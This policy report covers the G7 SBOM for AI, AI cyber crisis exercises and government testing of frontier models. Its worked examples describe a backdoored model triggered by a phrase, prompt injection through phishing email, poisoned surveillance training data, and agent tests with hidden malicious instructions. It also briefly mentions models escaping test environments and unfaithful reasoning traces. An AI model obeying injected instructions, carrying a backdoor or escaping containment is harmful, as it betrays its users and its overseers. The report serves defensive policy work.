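### How the SBOM for AI came about

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a piece of software. Most programs contain many components that other people wrote. After researchers announced a serious flaw in the logging library Log4j in December 2021, many organisations spent weeks finding out which of their systems contained the library. With an SBOM for each product, they could have searched the lists for Log4j.

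Governments agreed on the general idea of listing software components before they agreed on a version for AI. In September 2025, agencies from 15 countries, including every G7 country except the United Kingdom, signed CISA's *A Shared Vision of Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) for Cybersecurity* (2025).

At its Ottawa meeting in May 2025, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group endorsed a "Food for Thought" paper on a software bill of materials (SBOM) for AI, a list of an AI system's parts, and noted the need to avoid duplicating work elsewhere. The paper came out on 12 June as *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It set out the purpose of an SBOM for AI and the properties it should have, and proposed groups of information, called clusters, that it might contain.

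Experts from the agencies then worked out the details between August 2025 and February 2026, led by Italy's ACN and Germany's BSI. They made decisions by consensus in online and hybrid meetings, adding some clusters and dropping others. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published the resulting minimum elements on 12 May 2026. The publishers were the cybersecurity agencies of all seven countries, in collaboration with the European Commission, and included no AI safety institute.

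### The seven clusters

The agencies list 50 elements in seven clusters. These supplement the contents of an ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM), which still apply because an AI system is also software.

| Cluster | Elements | Main fields |
|---|---|---|
| The record itself (metadata) | 10 | Author, version, date and digital signature of the SBOM; data format; the tool that produced it; which components include or derive from others |
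| System properties | 9 | Name, producer and version; components; flow of data between them and to outside services; use of data; types of input and output; intended application area |
| Models | 13 | Name, identifier, version and producer; description; hash; architecture; training methods; licence; links to documentation |
| Datasets | 10 | Name, identifier and content; origin; sensitivity; statistical properties; hash; licence |
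| Infrastructure | 2 | Software needed to run the system; link to a list of the hardware |
| Security | 4 | Protective measures; standards and certifications; the producer's published security policy; link to known vulnerabilities |
| Performance | 2 | Security measurements, such as resistance to manipulation; operational figures, such as uptime |

The agencies distinguish between the author of the SBOM and the producer of the component in the metadata. These can be different organisations, for example when a buyer analyses a product whose supplier provides no SBOM. The author also records whether the information dates from before or after the software was assembled, since the contents may change in between. A digital signature lets the reader check who issued the SBOM and whether anyone has altered it since.

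The hash is the most useful field for exact identification. It is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and it changes if even one bit of the file changes. A company can compare hashes to confirm that the model on its server is the one the developer published. If the company has no access to the file, it should enter the hash as unknown.

The model description covers the model's abilities, known weaknesses and lineage, meaning the earlier models it derives from. Developers often adapt an existing model instead of training a new one, and a flaw in the original may carry over to the adapted model.

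The dataset cluster covers data used for training, fine-tuning and evaluation. Its origin field should show how the data was collected, for instance by crawling websites or under a commercial agreement, and how it was cleaned and labelled. For synthetic data, the field should also give the generation method. A separate field shows whether the data includes personal, copyrighted, medical or security-related material.

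Performance is the item least suited to an inventory. Uptime isn't a part of the system and can change every day, whereas a model's name and origin stay the same until someone replaces the model. Security measurements are more useful, but the agencies don't say which tests to use, so two suppliers could both report good resistance to manipulation after running completely different tests. AI safety institutes could help because they specialise in choosing and comparing such tests.

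### A worked example

Suppose a software company sells town councils an assistant called Deskhand, which summarises emails, finds documents and books meetings. The company built it on Linden, a language model whose weights a laboratory lets anyone download. (All three are invented.) The main entries in its SBOM might look like this:

| Part | What the company records | Cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Deskhand 4.2, the complete product | Name, producer, version, date, use in public administration | System properties |
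| Linden 2.1, the original model | Name, identifier, version, producer, hash, licence | Models |
| Linden-Desk, the company's fine-tuned copy | Its own name and hash; "fine-tuned from Linden 2.1" in the description | Models |
| A small model that matches questions to documents | Name, version, producer, hash | Models |
| 40,000 office emails for fine-tuning | Origin, cleaning steps, presence of personal data | Datasets |
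| Links to the council's email and calendar | Direction of the data flow; interfaces | System properties |
| The library that runs the models | Name and version | Infrastructure |
| A filter against prompt injection | Type of protection | Security |

Researchers then announce that Linden 2.1 contains a backdoor. A certain phrase in its input makes the model follow whatever instruction comes next. The national cybersecurity agency issues a warning with the model's name, identifier, version and hash.

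#### Finding who is affected

The company searches its SBOMs for Linden's identifier and version and finds that Deskhand contains it. A search by hash also works, but only because the company listed the original model. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so Linden-Desk has a different hash. If the company had listed only Linden-Desk, the only remaining clue would be its free-text description. One supplier may write "fine-tuned from Linden 2.1" and another "based on a leading open model", and an automated search would miss the second. The metadata field for derived components can record the connection in a more structured way, if the supplier fills it in.

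The system version and date show which releases of Deskhand contain the flawed model. The data flow shows how serious the problem is. Deskhand reads incoming email, so an outsider can send it the phrase, and it can also send email, so the hidden instruction could make it forward confidential messages. A council that already has the SBOM can learn this on the day of the warning without waiting for the supplier.

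The agency has less information. The application area suggests that public authorities use the product, but an SBOM does not list a product's customers. The G7 agencies also did not propose collecting SBOMs centrally. The agency therefore has to either ask suppliers whether they use Linden and then ask those that do who their customers are, or publish the warning and rely on suppliers and councils to search their own SBOMs.

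#### What the SBOM leaves open

The list doesn't show whether the backdoor survived fine-tuning or whether the filter blocks the phrase. Someone has to test Linden-Desk to find out, and an AI safety institute may be better equipped to do so than the cybersecurity agency or the supplier. The councils also need their email and system logs to check whether an attacker has already used the phrase, because the list doesn't show that either.

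It may also be unclear how much Deskhand can do without a person's approval, because the G7 elements have no field for this. A council is in much less danger if staff confirm every outgoing message than if the assistant sends messages by itself.

The search would be harder if the company had used Linden through another firm's online service. The company would then have no model file or hash of its own, and the service might have replaced the model without telling it. Once the company knows it has a problem, it probably has to go back to an earlier model, switch to another one or turn the assistant off, because it can't simply install a patch.

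ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) lists shorter response times as one of the main benefits of an SBOM. In this example, the SBOM would save the most time in finding the affected products, and much less in diagnosing and repairing them.

### Criticisms and replies

#### Missing information

The agencies considered adding an element for a system's autonomy (how far it makes decisions by itself). They agreed that autonomy matters for cybersecurity and that recording it would help people judge the damage from a compromise. They left it out because countries may deal with it differently, "including through safety requirements". The boundary between security and safety therefore kept autonomy off a technical list. The omission is understandable in a text that seven countries had to approve, but autonomy is one of the first things a defender would want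 to know about an agent.

Others say the guidance lacks information about the system while it runs. Dmitry Raidman, the chief technology officer of the software security company Cybeats, made this criticism in CyberScoop's *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI ‘ingredients list’*, though he called the guidance "amazing" and estimated that it covered 80 to 90 per cent of what people need. Friedman and Leiserson (2026) explain in *Driving AI Transparency* that a modern system may create an agent for one task, give it access to outside tools and delete it afterwards, so a list from last month won't include that agent. They don't think an SBOM can solve this, and regard monitoring live systems as a separate job for which the methods are still at an early stage. That seems right, since a list that recorded every temporary agent would become a log. The agencies themselves wrote that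 an SBOM is not enough and that organisations have to connect it to vulnerability scanners, security advisories and similar tools.

#### Whether the minimum is a minimum

Allan Friedman led US government work on SBOMs for years, most recently at CISA. He told CyberScoop that the agencies had mislabelled a useful document, because it lists what could be included but not what must be. He and Nick Leiserson contrast it with the US government's 2021 list for ordinary software, which was meant as a baseline.

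The complaint about the word "minimum" is only partly fair. A list can define what a complete SBOM contains without requiring anyone to produce one, and the agencies suggest that an SBOM for AI include all the elements. A bigger problem is that some fields are vague. Friedman and Leiserson mention "security controls" and "model input-output properties", which each company could fill in differently. Software couldn't reliably compare such answers across hundreds of suppliers, even though a person could read them. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, Friedman liked many of the clusters but found them hard to measure or even define consistently across organisations.

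He and Leiserson suggest 21 fields as a starting point, including one solely for a model's lineage, which would have helped in the Deskhand case. They admit that some of these fields are difficult too, because lineage is hard to describe when developers merge several models, and a dataset may have no clear country of origin.

They also object that the G7 agencies did not develop the elements in an open process with industry and researchers, as the American government had done for the earlier SBOM. They want a neutral non-profit to bring these groups together. Their employer, the Institute for Security and Technology, is a non-profit that does this kind of work, so they have some interest in the proposal. The proposal is still reasonable, because the people who have to fill in the fields know best which information they can get. The G7 agencies have said the list is open to refinement, but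 have not announced a public process for revising it.

#### Voluntary status and weak demand

The agencies wrote that the elements are not mandatory and create no requirements, standards or legislation. The G7 has no legal power to make them binding. In *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis expects the list to have some effect anyway, because voluntary guidance can end up in contracts, insurance questionnaires and procurement rules. The list also overlaps with the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems, so a company could use some of the same information for both.

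Evidence collected by Morgan Lewis suggests that American experience with ordinary SBOMs is mixed. Makers of internet-connected medical devices must submit an SBOM to the Food and Drug Administration, which can refuse an application without an adequate one. But the Commerce Department dropped a plan to require carmakers and importers to file SBOMs for connected vehicles after companies objected that the information was sensitive. In January 2026 the White House budget office also withdrew a general requirement that the government's software suppliers attest to their security practices, and left agencies to judge the risk themselves.

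Secrecy is a greater obstacle for AI. Friedman and Leiserson note that developers of the largest commercial models often treat their training data and model lineage as trade secrets. A software bill of materials (SBOM) may therefore have the most gaps for the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson would keep the fields for this information and have suppliers mark it as unknown. Buyers would at least see what a supplier can't or won't reveal, and could compare its answers with a competitor's.

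Friedman and Leiserson attribute the slow start to a circular problem. Customers don't ask for SBOMs because they don't know exactly what to request, and suppliers don't invest in them because few customers ask. If governments demanded SBOMs before people agreed on the contents, each buyer might want a different version. As a first step, Friedman and Leiserson propose contracts that require suppliers to keep an internal inventory of their AI components and answer questions about it. The payment card industry already requires a similar inventory for software. The drawback is that customers would have to trust the supplier's word until they receive the SBOM itself at a later stage.

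#### Immature tools

Daniel Bardenstein, chief executive of the security company Manifest Cyber, welcomed the guidance but doubted that organisations could easily carry it out, according to CyberScoop. In SecurityWeek's *G7 Countries Release AI SBOM Guidance*, Nigel Douglas of the software supply chain company Cloudsmith argued that a company can't reconstruct a component's origin by documenting it afterwards, and that developers using AI tools often add code without formal review. He thinks companies have to generate SBOMs automatically and continuously while they build the software. Both companies sell products or services in this area and would benefit from more demand for SBOMs, but Douglas's point about timing still holds. For example, if nobody recorded where 40,000 emails came from when a company collected them, the company can't recover that information by filling in a form later.

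Companies can record the information in existing formats. The most common are SPDX and CycloneDX, and the maintainers of both have added ways to describe models and datasets. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) notes that SPDX is also an international standard, ISO/IEC 5962:2021. However, there is no agreement on which fields everyone should fill in and how.

### Signs of adoption

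The clearest early response has come from toolmakers. CyBeats announced in *SBOM's Moment of Validation at the UN's AI for Good Summit* that its product checks SBOMs against the G7 elements and flags the missing ones. OpenRegTech's *G7 SBOM for AI* turns the elements into a machine-readable vocabulary, although it is only at version 0.1.0. Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that claims to be producing SBOMs for AI internally, possibly because it expects government requirements. They don't name the contractors, so outsiders can't check how closely these SBOMs follow the G7 elements.

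In a December 2025 guide, CISA and its partners advised industrial operators to request an SBOM from suppliers of equipment that contains AI. They cited the G7's vision paper but described its contents as "potential additional elements", and they set the same minimum for AI as for any other software. By the following May, the G7 agencies, including CISA, were presenting the AI elements as an addition to the ordinary minimum. An operator who follows the industrial guide exactly would therefore ask for less than the G7 now suggests.

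As of early December 2026, no G7 government appears to require the AI elements in its own purchases. Such a requirement would be the most direct way to create demand for them, and governments could impose it without new powers over AI developers.

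## Crisis simulations and what they have tested

Agencies run crisis simulations to see how people would use their plans and guidance under pressure. On AI, these have mostly been tabletop exercises, in which participants discuss an invented incident as facilitators reveal it, without touching a live system. CISA held two in 2024, and ANSSI held a larger one in Paris in February 2025. In October 2026 the G7 finance ministers agreed to hold exercises too. The exercises so far have produced training material, recommendations and an American playbook, but little evidence of how several governments would handle an attack on an AI system together.

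### The Paris exercise of February 2025

ANSSI organised the exercise at Campus Cyber on 11 February 2025, the second day of the AI Action Summit. It said it did so because AI and cybersecurity experts do not cooperate enough. It wanted to bring them together over a shared problem, spread good practice for handling attacks on AI systems, and explore what information organisations could exchange during a serious incident.

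According to ANSSI, the exercise brought together 200 professionals of about 20 nationalities and more than 70 companies, from start-ups to the largest technology firms. Another 50 people acted as facilitators or observers, which is probably why ANSSI's notes on the discussions, *Synthèse des échanges des participants autour des questions directrices*, give a total of 250 participants.

The organisers divided the participants among crisis rooms so that each room had a similar mix of industrial companies, AI experts, cybersecurity experts and crisis managers. Two facilitators led each room, one a specialist in crisis management and the other in the security of AI. They revealed the story in stages over an afternoon. At each stage they asked the room to assess the situation, make decisions and discuss some of the 11 guiding questions.

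Several questions were about responding to the crisis, such as what an organisation would do first, how it would isolate the affected system and how it would work out the effect on its most important customers. Others were about preparation, including how to choose a model or supplier and how suppliers should tell customers about flaws. Two questions overlapped heavily because both covered how monitoring would change after a confirmed attack on a model in use.

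#### A data leak through an office assistant

Both storylines involve the same invented AI supplier. One of its products is an open-source model that many companies use to summarise email and search documents. Researchers find a flaw in the model and make it public, and CERT-FR issues an alert. Users then have to protect themselves before attackers exploit the flaw.

In ANSSI's briefing for facilitators, opportunistic attackers are the first to exploit the published flaw. They combine it with targeted phishing emails and prompt injection to extract confidential information from several companies, including Novatrade Capital, an invented finance firm. The phishing emails presumably contain the hidden instructions, since the assistant's functions include reading email. The stolen data appears online in the last phase of the exercise.

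The attackers want sensitive data about critical activities that Novatrade runs on ordinary IT systems, and they use the AI system only to reach it. To assess the damage, Novatrade would need to know everything the assistant could access. A company that had connected its assistant to every shared folder on the first day without recording it would struggle to tell its customers what had leaked.

#### A false alarm at an airport

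The supplier also sells proprietary models that it adapts to particular tasks. The second storyline begins before the players know anything about it:

1. Attackers working for a state break into the supplier's office network.
2. They move from there to the system on which the supplier develops its AI.
3. They poison the training data of a video-surveillance model, so that a certain symbol will later make it misbehave.
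4. Northgate, an invented international airport, puts the model into service.
5. The attackers get the symbol in front of the airport's cameras.
6. The model behaves erratically and triggers a false alarm.
7. The disruption grows until the airport has to evacuate.

The airport has bought a model with a backdoor that ordinary acceptance tests would probably not have revealed. When the alarm sounds, the staff can't stop to investigate, so evacuating is the responsible choice even though it is what the attackers want. The staff then need the supplier's help to decide whether to reopen with the cameras' software switched on, but the supplier may not yet know that anyone broke into its network.

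ANSSI had said days earlier that conventional attacks were more credible than elaborate poisoning, so the airport case is the less likely of the two. It is still useful in an exercise because Northgate could spend days treating the incident as a faulty product, whereas Novatrade knows it has been attacked once its data is online.

### What the participants concluded

#### Repair, isolation and diagnosis

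Participants doubted that suppliers could patch a model the way they patch other software. Many customers fine-tune the model they buy, and an update may undo or break their changes. The exact word or phrase that triggers a flaw can also be hard to identify, which makes it difficult to write a useful warning. Participants discussed stopgaps such as stronger filters around the model, temporary replacement with a corrected version, and small weight adjustments that customers could apply by following instructions.

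There was wide agreement that the organisation should first cut the suspect machine off from the internet but leave the power on, because switching it off could destroy evidence. Isolating an AI system takes more thought than disconnecting one server, because its models, training data and connections to other software may be in different places, and the organisation has to separate the affected parts without stopping everything else.

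Participants also found it hard to tell whether a strange result came from an attack or a malfunction. They recommended crisis teams with several kinds of expertise, so that people who understand the model can work on this question with people who understand intruders. The recommendation follows from the airport case and is probably the best argument for ANSSI's decision to put both groups in the same rooms.

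ANSSI's notes are less clear on whether organisations need a new kind of crisis management for AI. Under one guiding question, the agency first records that existing strategies need a significant overhaul, not just adaptation. A few paragraphs later, it records that a deep rethink is unnecessary and that organisations should add AI to their existing plans. It also calls AI a paradigm shift for cybersecurity, then advises against presenting it as a "game changer".

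Participants in different rooms may well have reached different conclusions. ANSSI doesn't attribute the views or give numbers, so readers can't tell which had more support. Its main report takes the milder position that existing crisis arrangements fully apply to AI but have to take its peculiarities into account. This advice is more practical for most companies, which already struggle to keep one crisis plan up to date.

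#### Eight issues and four groups of recommendations

The agency sorted the discussions into eight issues:

- knowing and controlling the AI supply chain, including data sellers and model providers
- securing the models and data themselves as well as the systems around them
- finding flaws in AI models and sharing information about them
- making AI systems auditable, so that investigators can detect and explain anomalies
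- including AI in existing plans for cyber resilience
- losing control of critical activities by deploying AI carelessly
- giving AI security a proper place in the organisation's cyber governance
- dividing responsibility between AI suppliers and their customers

The participants' 30 recommendations fall into four groups.

| Group | Number | Examples | Where it would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
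| Governance | 7 | Audit suppliers; assess risks regularly; train AI staff in security and security staff in AI | Northgate might have asked how its supplier protected training data |
| Protection | 10 | Attack one's own models as a test; restrict access; keep training separate from other environments | The intruders would have found it harder to get from the supplier's office network to its training data |
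| Defence | 7 | Monitor for AI-specific anomalies; write alerts that data scientists can use; prepare ways to update or replace a model | Novatrade's AI team might have understood the CERT-FR alert in time |
| Resilience | 6 | Plan manual replacements for AI; limit automatic decisions; include AI in crisis exercises | Northgate could have kept operating without the cameras' software |

ANSSI states that the recommendations summarise the discussions and do not commit the participants or the organisers. The disclaimer probably made it easier for people from competing companies to speak openly. It also means that no one has to carry out the recommendations, including ANSSI, which would be the natural body to act on some of them. For example, one recommendation is about clearer alerts, and ANSSI's CERT-FR publishes bulletins of that kind.

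Much of the advice, such as limiting automation and keeping a way to work without AI, was already in the risk analysis behind the scenario. When organisers build a scenario from a list of risks, participants tend to recommend the measures that go with the list. The more specific points, such as readable alerts for data scientists and repairs that don't require retraining, are better evidence that the discussion added something, because they are the kind of advice that comes from people who run these systems.

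The participants suggested recording a model's written chain of reasoning so that investigators could later reconstruct why it behaved oddly. Such records can help, but investigators shouldn't treat them as a reliable log, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its answer.

### What a discussion can show about cooperation

ANSSI began from the view that the AI and cybersecurity communities cooperate too little. The participants agreed, and described the separation between researchers in the two fields as a major obstacle to finding and sharing new flaws. Their testimony is useful because they work in these fields, but it is weak as independent confirmation because the organisers had invited them to an event about that problem.

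ANSSI also reported that AI experts came to understand cybersecurity better and that security experts gained a more realistic view of AI's weaknesses. This is plausible, since the participants spent an afternoon in the same room, but ANSSI published no before-and-after survey and no later check on whether they stayed in touch. It cites 57 press articles as a sign of greater awareness, but the number of articles measures publicity.

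The mixed rooms also limit the evidence, because they tested only whether strangers from the two fields could talk to each other. In a real crisis, Novatrade's data scientists would have to work with their own company's security team, whatever the history, reporting lines and budget disputes between them. Participants who get on well at Campus Cyber may return to companies where nobody from the AI team is on the crisis call list.

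A tabletop exercise is much better at exposing gaps in a plan than at proving that the plan works. If nobody in the room knows who can order the supplier to withdraw a model, a single exercise is enough to reveal the problem. But if everyone says they would isolate the system within ten minutes, the organisers have learned only what people intend to do, because a discussion can't test whether the right person would have the password at two in the morning.

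The exercise also did not test the parts of the scenario that the organisers had written in advance, such as CERT-FR's alert. Participants could discuss how to respond to the alert, but the exercise did not show how quickly the agency would have learned of the flaw or whether it could have written a clear warning that day.

ANSSI could get stronger evidence with fairly little effort. It could send volunteer companies a mock alert without warning and time how long it takes to reach someone who can change the model. It could also repeat the same scenario with the same companies a year later to see which gaps remain. ANSSI has not announced plans for either, though individual companies may have done something similar with the published materials.

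### The American exercises of 2024

CISA ran its two exercises through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with companies and other public bodies. In June 2024, more than 50 AI specialists from government and industry met at a Microsoft site in Virginia and spent four hours on a simulated security incident involving an AI system. The second exercise, held that September at Scale AI's headquarters in San Francisco, simulated one in the financial sector.

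CISA had a narrower aim than ANSSI later had in Paris. It wanted to work out what companies and government should tell each other during an incident, and it used the exercises to write a playbook, which it published in January 2025. The first exercise informed the draft, and the second let participants correct it. Tabletop exercises suit this work because a discussion can show that an instruction is unclear or that two agencies each expect the other to call the victim.

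The French exercise was larger and better documented. Anyone can rerun ANSSI's scenario, whereas CISA published only brief descriptions of its own. Participants in the American exercises had more definite steps to follow afterwards, because a playbook lists whom to contact and what to include, while many of the Paris recommendations leave the details to each organisation. A national agency could combine the two methods by using ANSSI's scenario to test its own contact procedures.

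Larger cyber exercises do not seem to have given AI a comparable role. The EU's Cyber Europe exercise in June 2024, for example, focused on attacks on energy infrastructure. It involved national agencies, EU bodies and energy companies, many of which would have to coordinate in a real crisis. AI exercises have had realistic technical scenarios but have not included that kind of coordination between authorities.

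### The finance ministries' plans

#### The cross-border exercise of May 2026

The G7 financial authorities have more practice coordinating across borders. On 18 May 2026 they completed a simulation of a large cyberattack on all G7 jurisdictions at once. The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *G7 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026) records that finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities took part.

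The group had run a similar exercise in 2024. It used the 2026 sessions to test improvements it had identified in earlier simulations and workshops, and it has adopted a long-term strategy to hold exercises more often. Repeating an exercise after making changes is a better way to learn than holding a single event, because participants can find out whether the changes helped. The group did not publish the results, so outsiders don't know whether the improvements worked.

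The G7 Cyber Expert Group did not mention AI when it described the scenario, and it named no cybersecurity agency or AI safety institute among the participants. The simulation ended the day before the G7 finance ministers agreed to exchange more information about frontier models, according to the Financial Services Agency's *Summary of the Joint Press Conference by Minister Katayama* (2026). The organisers had presumably planned most of the exercise before Anthropic announced Mythos in April.

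#### The October decision

Pressure for an exercise on AI grew over the summer, after the G7's *Leaders Statement for a More Balanced Durable Resilient Growth* (2026) tasked finance officials with following up on frontier AI. At the end of August, Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, wrote to the G20 finance ministers and central bank governors that cyber risk from frontier AI was the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system. He asked financial firms and technology providers to prepare for several firms failing at once, or for trouble at a shared technology provider (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*).

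The G7 finance ministers and central bank governors met in Bangkok on 15 October. The next day Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, told reporters that they had approved tabletop exercises on the most advanced AI models, an idea their deputies had already discussed. A Japanese finance ministry official told Reuters that the authorities will simulate AI-driven cyberattacks, test how they can respond, and use the results to check their procedures and revise their crisis manuals. Private financial institutions may join, depending on the scenario (Reuters, cited in Colliander, 2026, *AI-attacker mot banker ökar*).

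The French presidency was vaguer. Radiocor's *G7: comunicato, discussioni su rischi AI per settore finanziario* (2026) quotes a passage of its communiqué in which the ministers and governors "discussed" the effect of frontier models on cyber risk in finance and ways to strengthen collective preparedness, but the passage does not mention exercises. The public evidence for the decision therefore comes mainly from Katayama and her ministry. There is little reason to doubt them, but the G7 has made a weaker public commitment than the headlines suggested.

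The reports also differ on the purpose of the exercise. According to the Italian news agency, the Financial Times had earlier reported possible exercises to assess how dangerous frontier AI agents are, whereas the Japanese official described a test of the authorities' response. A tabletop exercise can serve only the second purpose, because finding out what a model can do requires running it on a test range, as AISI does.

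Officials had not set a date by 17 October, according to EconoTimes, and no scenario appears to have become public since. France's presidency ends in December, so much of the work may fall to the United States. The handover could go more smoothly than it would for other G7 projects. A senior US Treasury official said in the account of the May exercise that the department looked forward to deepening practical cooperation through the group during the American presidency.

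#### What AI should change in the scenario

Changing the May scenario so that the attackers used AI would teach the participants little, because a central bank facing a failed payment system has much the same decisions to make whether a person or a model wrote the malicious code.

AI has more effect on the pace of attacks and the number of victims. Colliander cites an International Monetary Fund finding that in more than 70 per cent of cases in 2026, software suppliers had barely managed to fix a flaw before attackers exploited it, up 20 percentage points from the year before. A realistic scenario might therefore begin with many banks exposed to the same new flaw and no patch available. Supervisors would have to decide whether to let banks disconnect important services, and whether a bank in one country may do so when banks in another depend on it.

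Another scenario could start with a compromised AI provider that many banks use, the concentration risk that the finance group described in 2025. Each bank might reasonably want to switch the service off, but if they all did so at once, they could cause more disruption than the attack. A joint exercise is one of the few ways to rehearse this.

Responding to either scenario would require people from outside finance. Cybersecurity agencies would know how the flaw works and who else is affected, and an AI safety institute might be able to test whether a compromised model was safe to use again. As far as its organisers have said, the May exercise included only financial authorities. If the new exercises are also limited to them, participants will have to assume that this technical advice arrives on time, although getting it may be the hardest part of a real crisis.

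Recovery deserves as much attention as coordination. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in October that banks could no longer assume their defences would withstand AI-driven attacks, and the Bank is working with them on plans for rebuilding their systems from scratch. A tabletop exercise can show that two banks are relying on the same contractor to help them rebuild, but a bank has to try rebuilding on real machines to find out whether it takes two days or two weeks.

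Supervisors also find weaknesses through inspections. Sweden's financial regulator examined 50 banks, insurers, payment firms and trading platforms and reported in May 2026 that many did not meet EU rules on digital resilience. Some had shortcomings in their continuity, crisis and recovery plans. In September the regulator began visiting firms to check how they protect themselves against attacks that use advanced AI. Inspections are better than exercises for checking whether a plan exists and is complete, but once a plan is in place, an exercise is more useful because it shows whether people understand the plan and whether it conflicts with someone else's.

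### Documented uses and functions still untested

Training is the best-documented use. ANSSI's English-language kit contains the scenario, guiding questions, a guide for players, and a briefing and background file for facilitators. A company with no specialist in crisis exercises could run the exercise in an afternoon and replace the airport with its own factory or hospital. ANSSI encourages organisations to do this but has not published how many have.

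Exercises have also helped agencies write procedures. CISA's playbook is the clearest example, and the G7 finance ministries intend to use exercises to revise their crisis manuals. The recommendations ANSSI drew from exercises are less procedural, though a company could turn several of them into instructions for its staff.

The largest gap in what the simulations have tested is decisions between governments. The Paris exercise had participants of about 20 nationalities, but none of its 11 questions covered what one government should tell another. If airports in five countries had bought the poisoned surveillance model, the first country to discover the symbol would have had to decide whether to warn the others before it was certain, and whether to publish a warning that might show other attackers how to trigger the alarm. If one government then told its airports to remove the model and another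 kept it in service, passengers and airlines would want to know which government was right.

When the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026, users in other countries lost access without notice. An exercise could start with a similar order and test how much warning the American government would give its partners, what those partners would do about public services that relied on the models, and who would decide when it was safe to restore access. The G7 finance group rehearses cross-border coordination only among financial authorities, but these questions also involve cybersecurity agencies, AI institutes and ministers.

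No public exercise has tested the hand-over from an AI safety institute to a cybersecurity agency either. The published scenarios start with an attack or a known flaw rather than a confidential test result. If such a result were the starting point, the institute's staff would need to know what they could tell the agency right away, and whether the agency could pass it on to a foreign partner. A tabletop exercise suits this problem well because it is mostly about permission and responsibility, which people can work through in a discussion.

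The Paris scenario also does not cover incidents without an attacker, such as the models' escapes from test environments in the summer of 2026. Both of its stories involve hostile people. When a model escapes, the developer is the source of the problem, the main witness and the company best able to stop it. An agency that has practised only for attacks by criminals and hostile states might lose time looking for an intruder.

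## Testing frontier models and sharing access to them

A cybersecurity agency can warn people about a new model's hacking ability only if somebody has tested the model, and the tester usually needs the developer's permission. The best-documented case is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Britain's AISI tested it before release. The French and American cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and CISA, had no access weeks later. In June the US government barred foreigners from using its successor, and G7 leaders discussed how allies might get access again.

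### From a model test to security advice

Testing starts with access to the models. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the American institute, now CAISI, access to their major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Testers can learn more if they get more than the finished product. According to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026), Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received models at several stages of development, along with early safeguards and internal security information. Early access matters because the developer can still change the safeguards before launch.

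The institute then tests how well the model can hack, usually with its safeguards switched off, and separately tests how well the safeguards hold. An agency needs both results. If a very capable model has strong safeguards, the main dangers are that somebody steals it or that another developer soon releases a similar one. If its safeguards are weak, any customer could use it for an attack.

Next, AISI and the cybersecurity agency have to judge together how closely the test resembles the networks that hospitals and companies run. AISI's test networks have had no defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI knows these limits, but the agency has a better idea of how many real networks are just as badly defended.

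Finally, the institute may brief the government, ask the developer to strengthen a safeguard, or help the agency with public advice. Anthropic, for example, has changed its defences because of what government testers found.

### The International Network and its joint tests

AI safety institutes compare their methods in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members include institutes or government offices from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, as well as the European Commission. Four of these countries are outside the G7, and two G7 members, Germany and Italy, take part only through the Commission. The Network's work is more hands-on than that of the G7 groups because its members run tests together.

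Members had run three joint exercises by July 2025. In the first, in November 2024, they tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1. In the second, in February 2025, they examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry. Members concluded from this early work that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

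#### The 2025 exercise on agents

The third exercise was the largest and covered AI agents. AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists participants from every member named above except the United States, which was also missing from the second exercise's list. The participants cared more about how to test agents than about the scores, and they kept the models' names secret.

Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The testers gave two models about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, using simulated tools to prevent real harm. Some tasks were openly malicious, while others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger, or a list of posts to publish that included a password.

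The agents behaved safely in about 40 per cent of tasks in English, and the best result in any language was about 57 per cent for one model and 35 per cent for the other. In an earlier exercise, which used ordinary conversation, the best results were about 99 per cent. The two exercises used different models and topics, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a model may refuse a harmful request in a chat and still carry it out as an agent.

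The United Kingdom led the cybersecurity half. Testers from AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia gave two other models hacking puzzles from two public collections, Intercode and the harder Cybench. They then varied one setting at a time, such as the instructions, the tools or the number of tokens (pieces of text) a model could use per attempt. The full evaluation report, by Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, gives the results:

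- **The choice of puzzles** mattered most. The better model solved 67.5 per cent of Intercode tasks but only 10.5 per cent of Cybench tasks under the standard settings.
- **A larger budget** hardly helped. Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes.
- **Taking away a tool** mostly made the models work harder. When testers removed the tool for running Python programs, the models started Python another way. One used 120 times as many tokens on Intercode as before.
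- **Faults in the test environment** affected between 13 and 40 per cent of the tasks that the models failed, so the scores may understate their ability.

The first result is the most important for a cybersecurity agency. Knowing that a model solves two thirds of hacking tasks is of little use unless the agency knows which tasks.

#### Where the evaluators agreed and disagreed

By the time the full report came out in January 2026, the participants had agreed that testers should try out the settings on a few tasks first, set the token limit beyond the point where more tokens stop helping, and check that each task is solvable. They also found that five attempts per task gave about as much certainty as ten.

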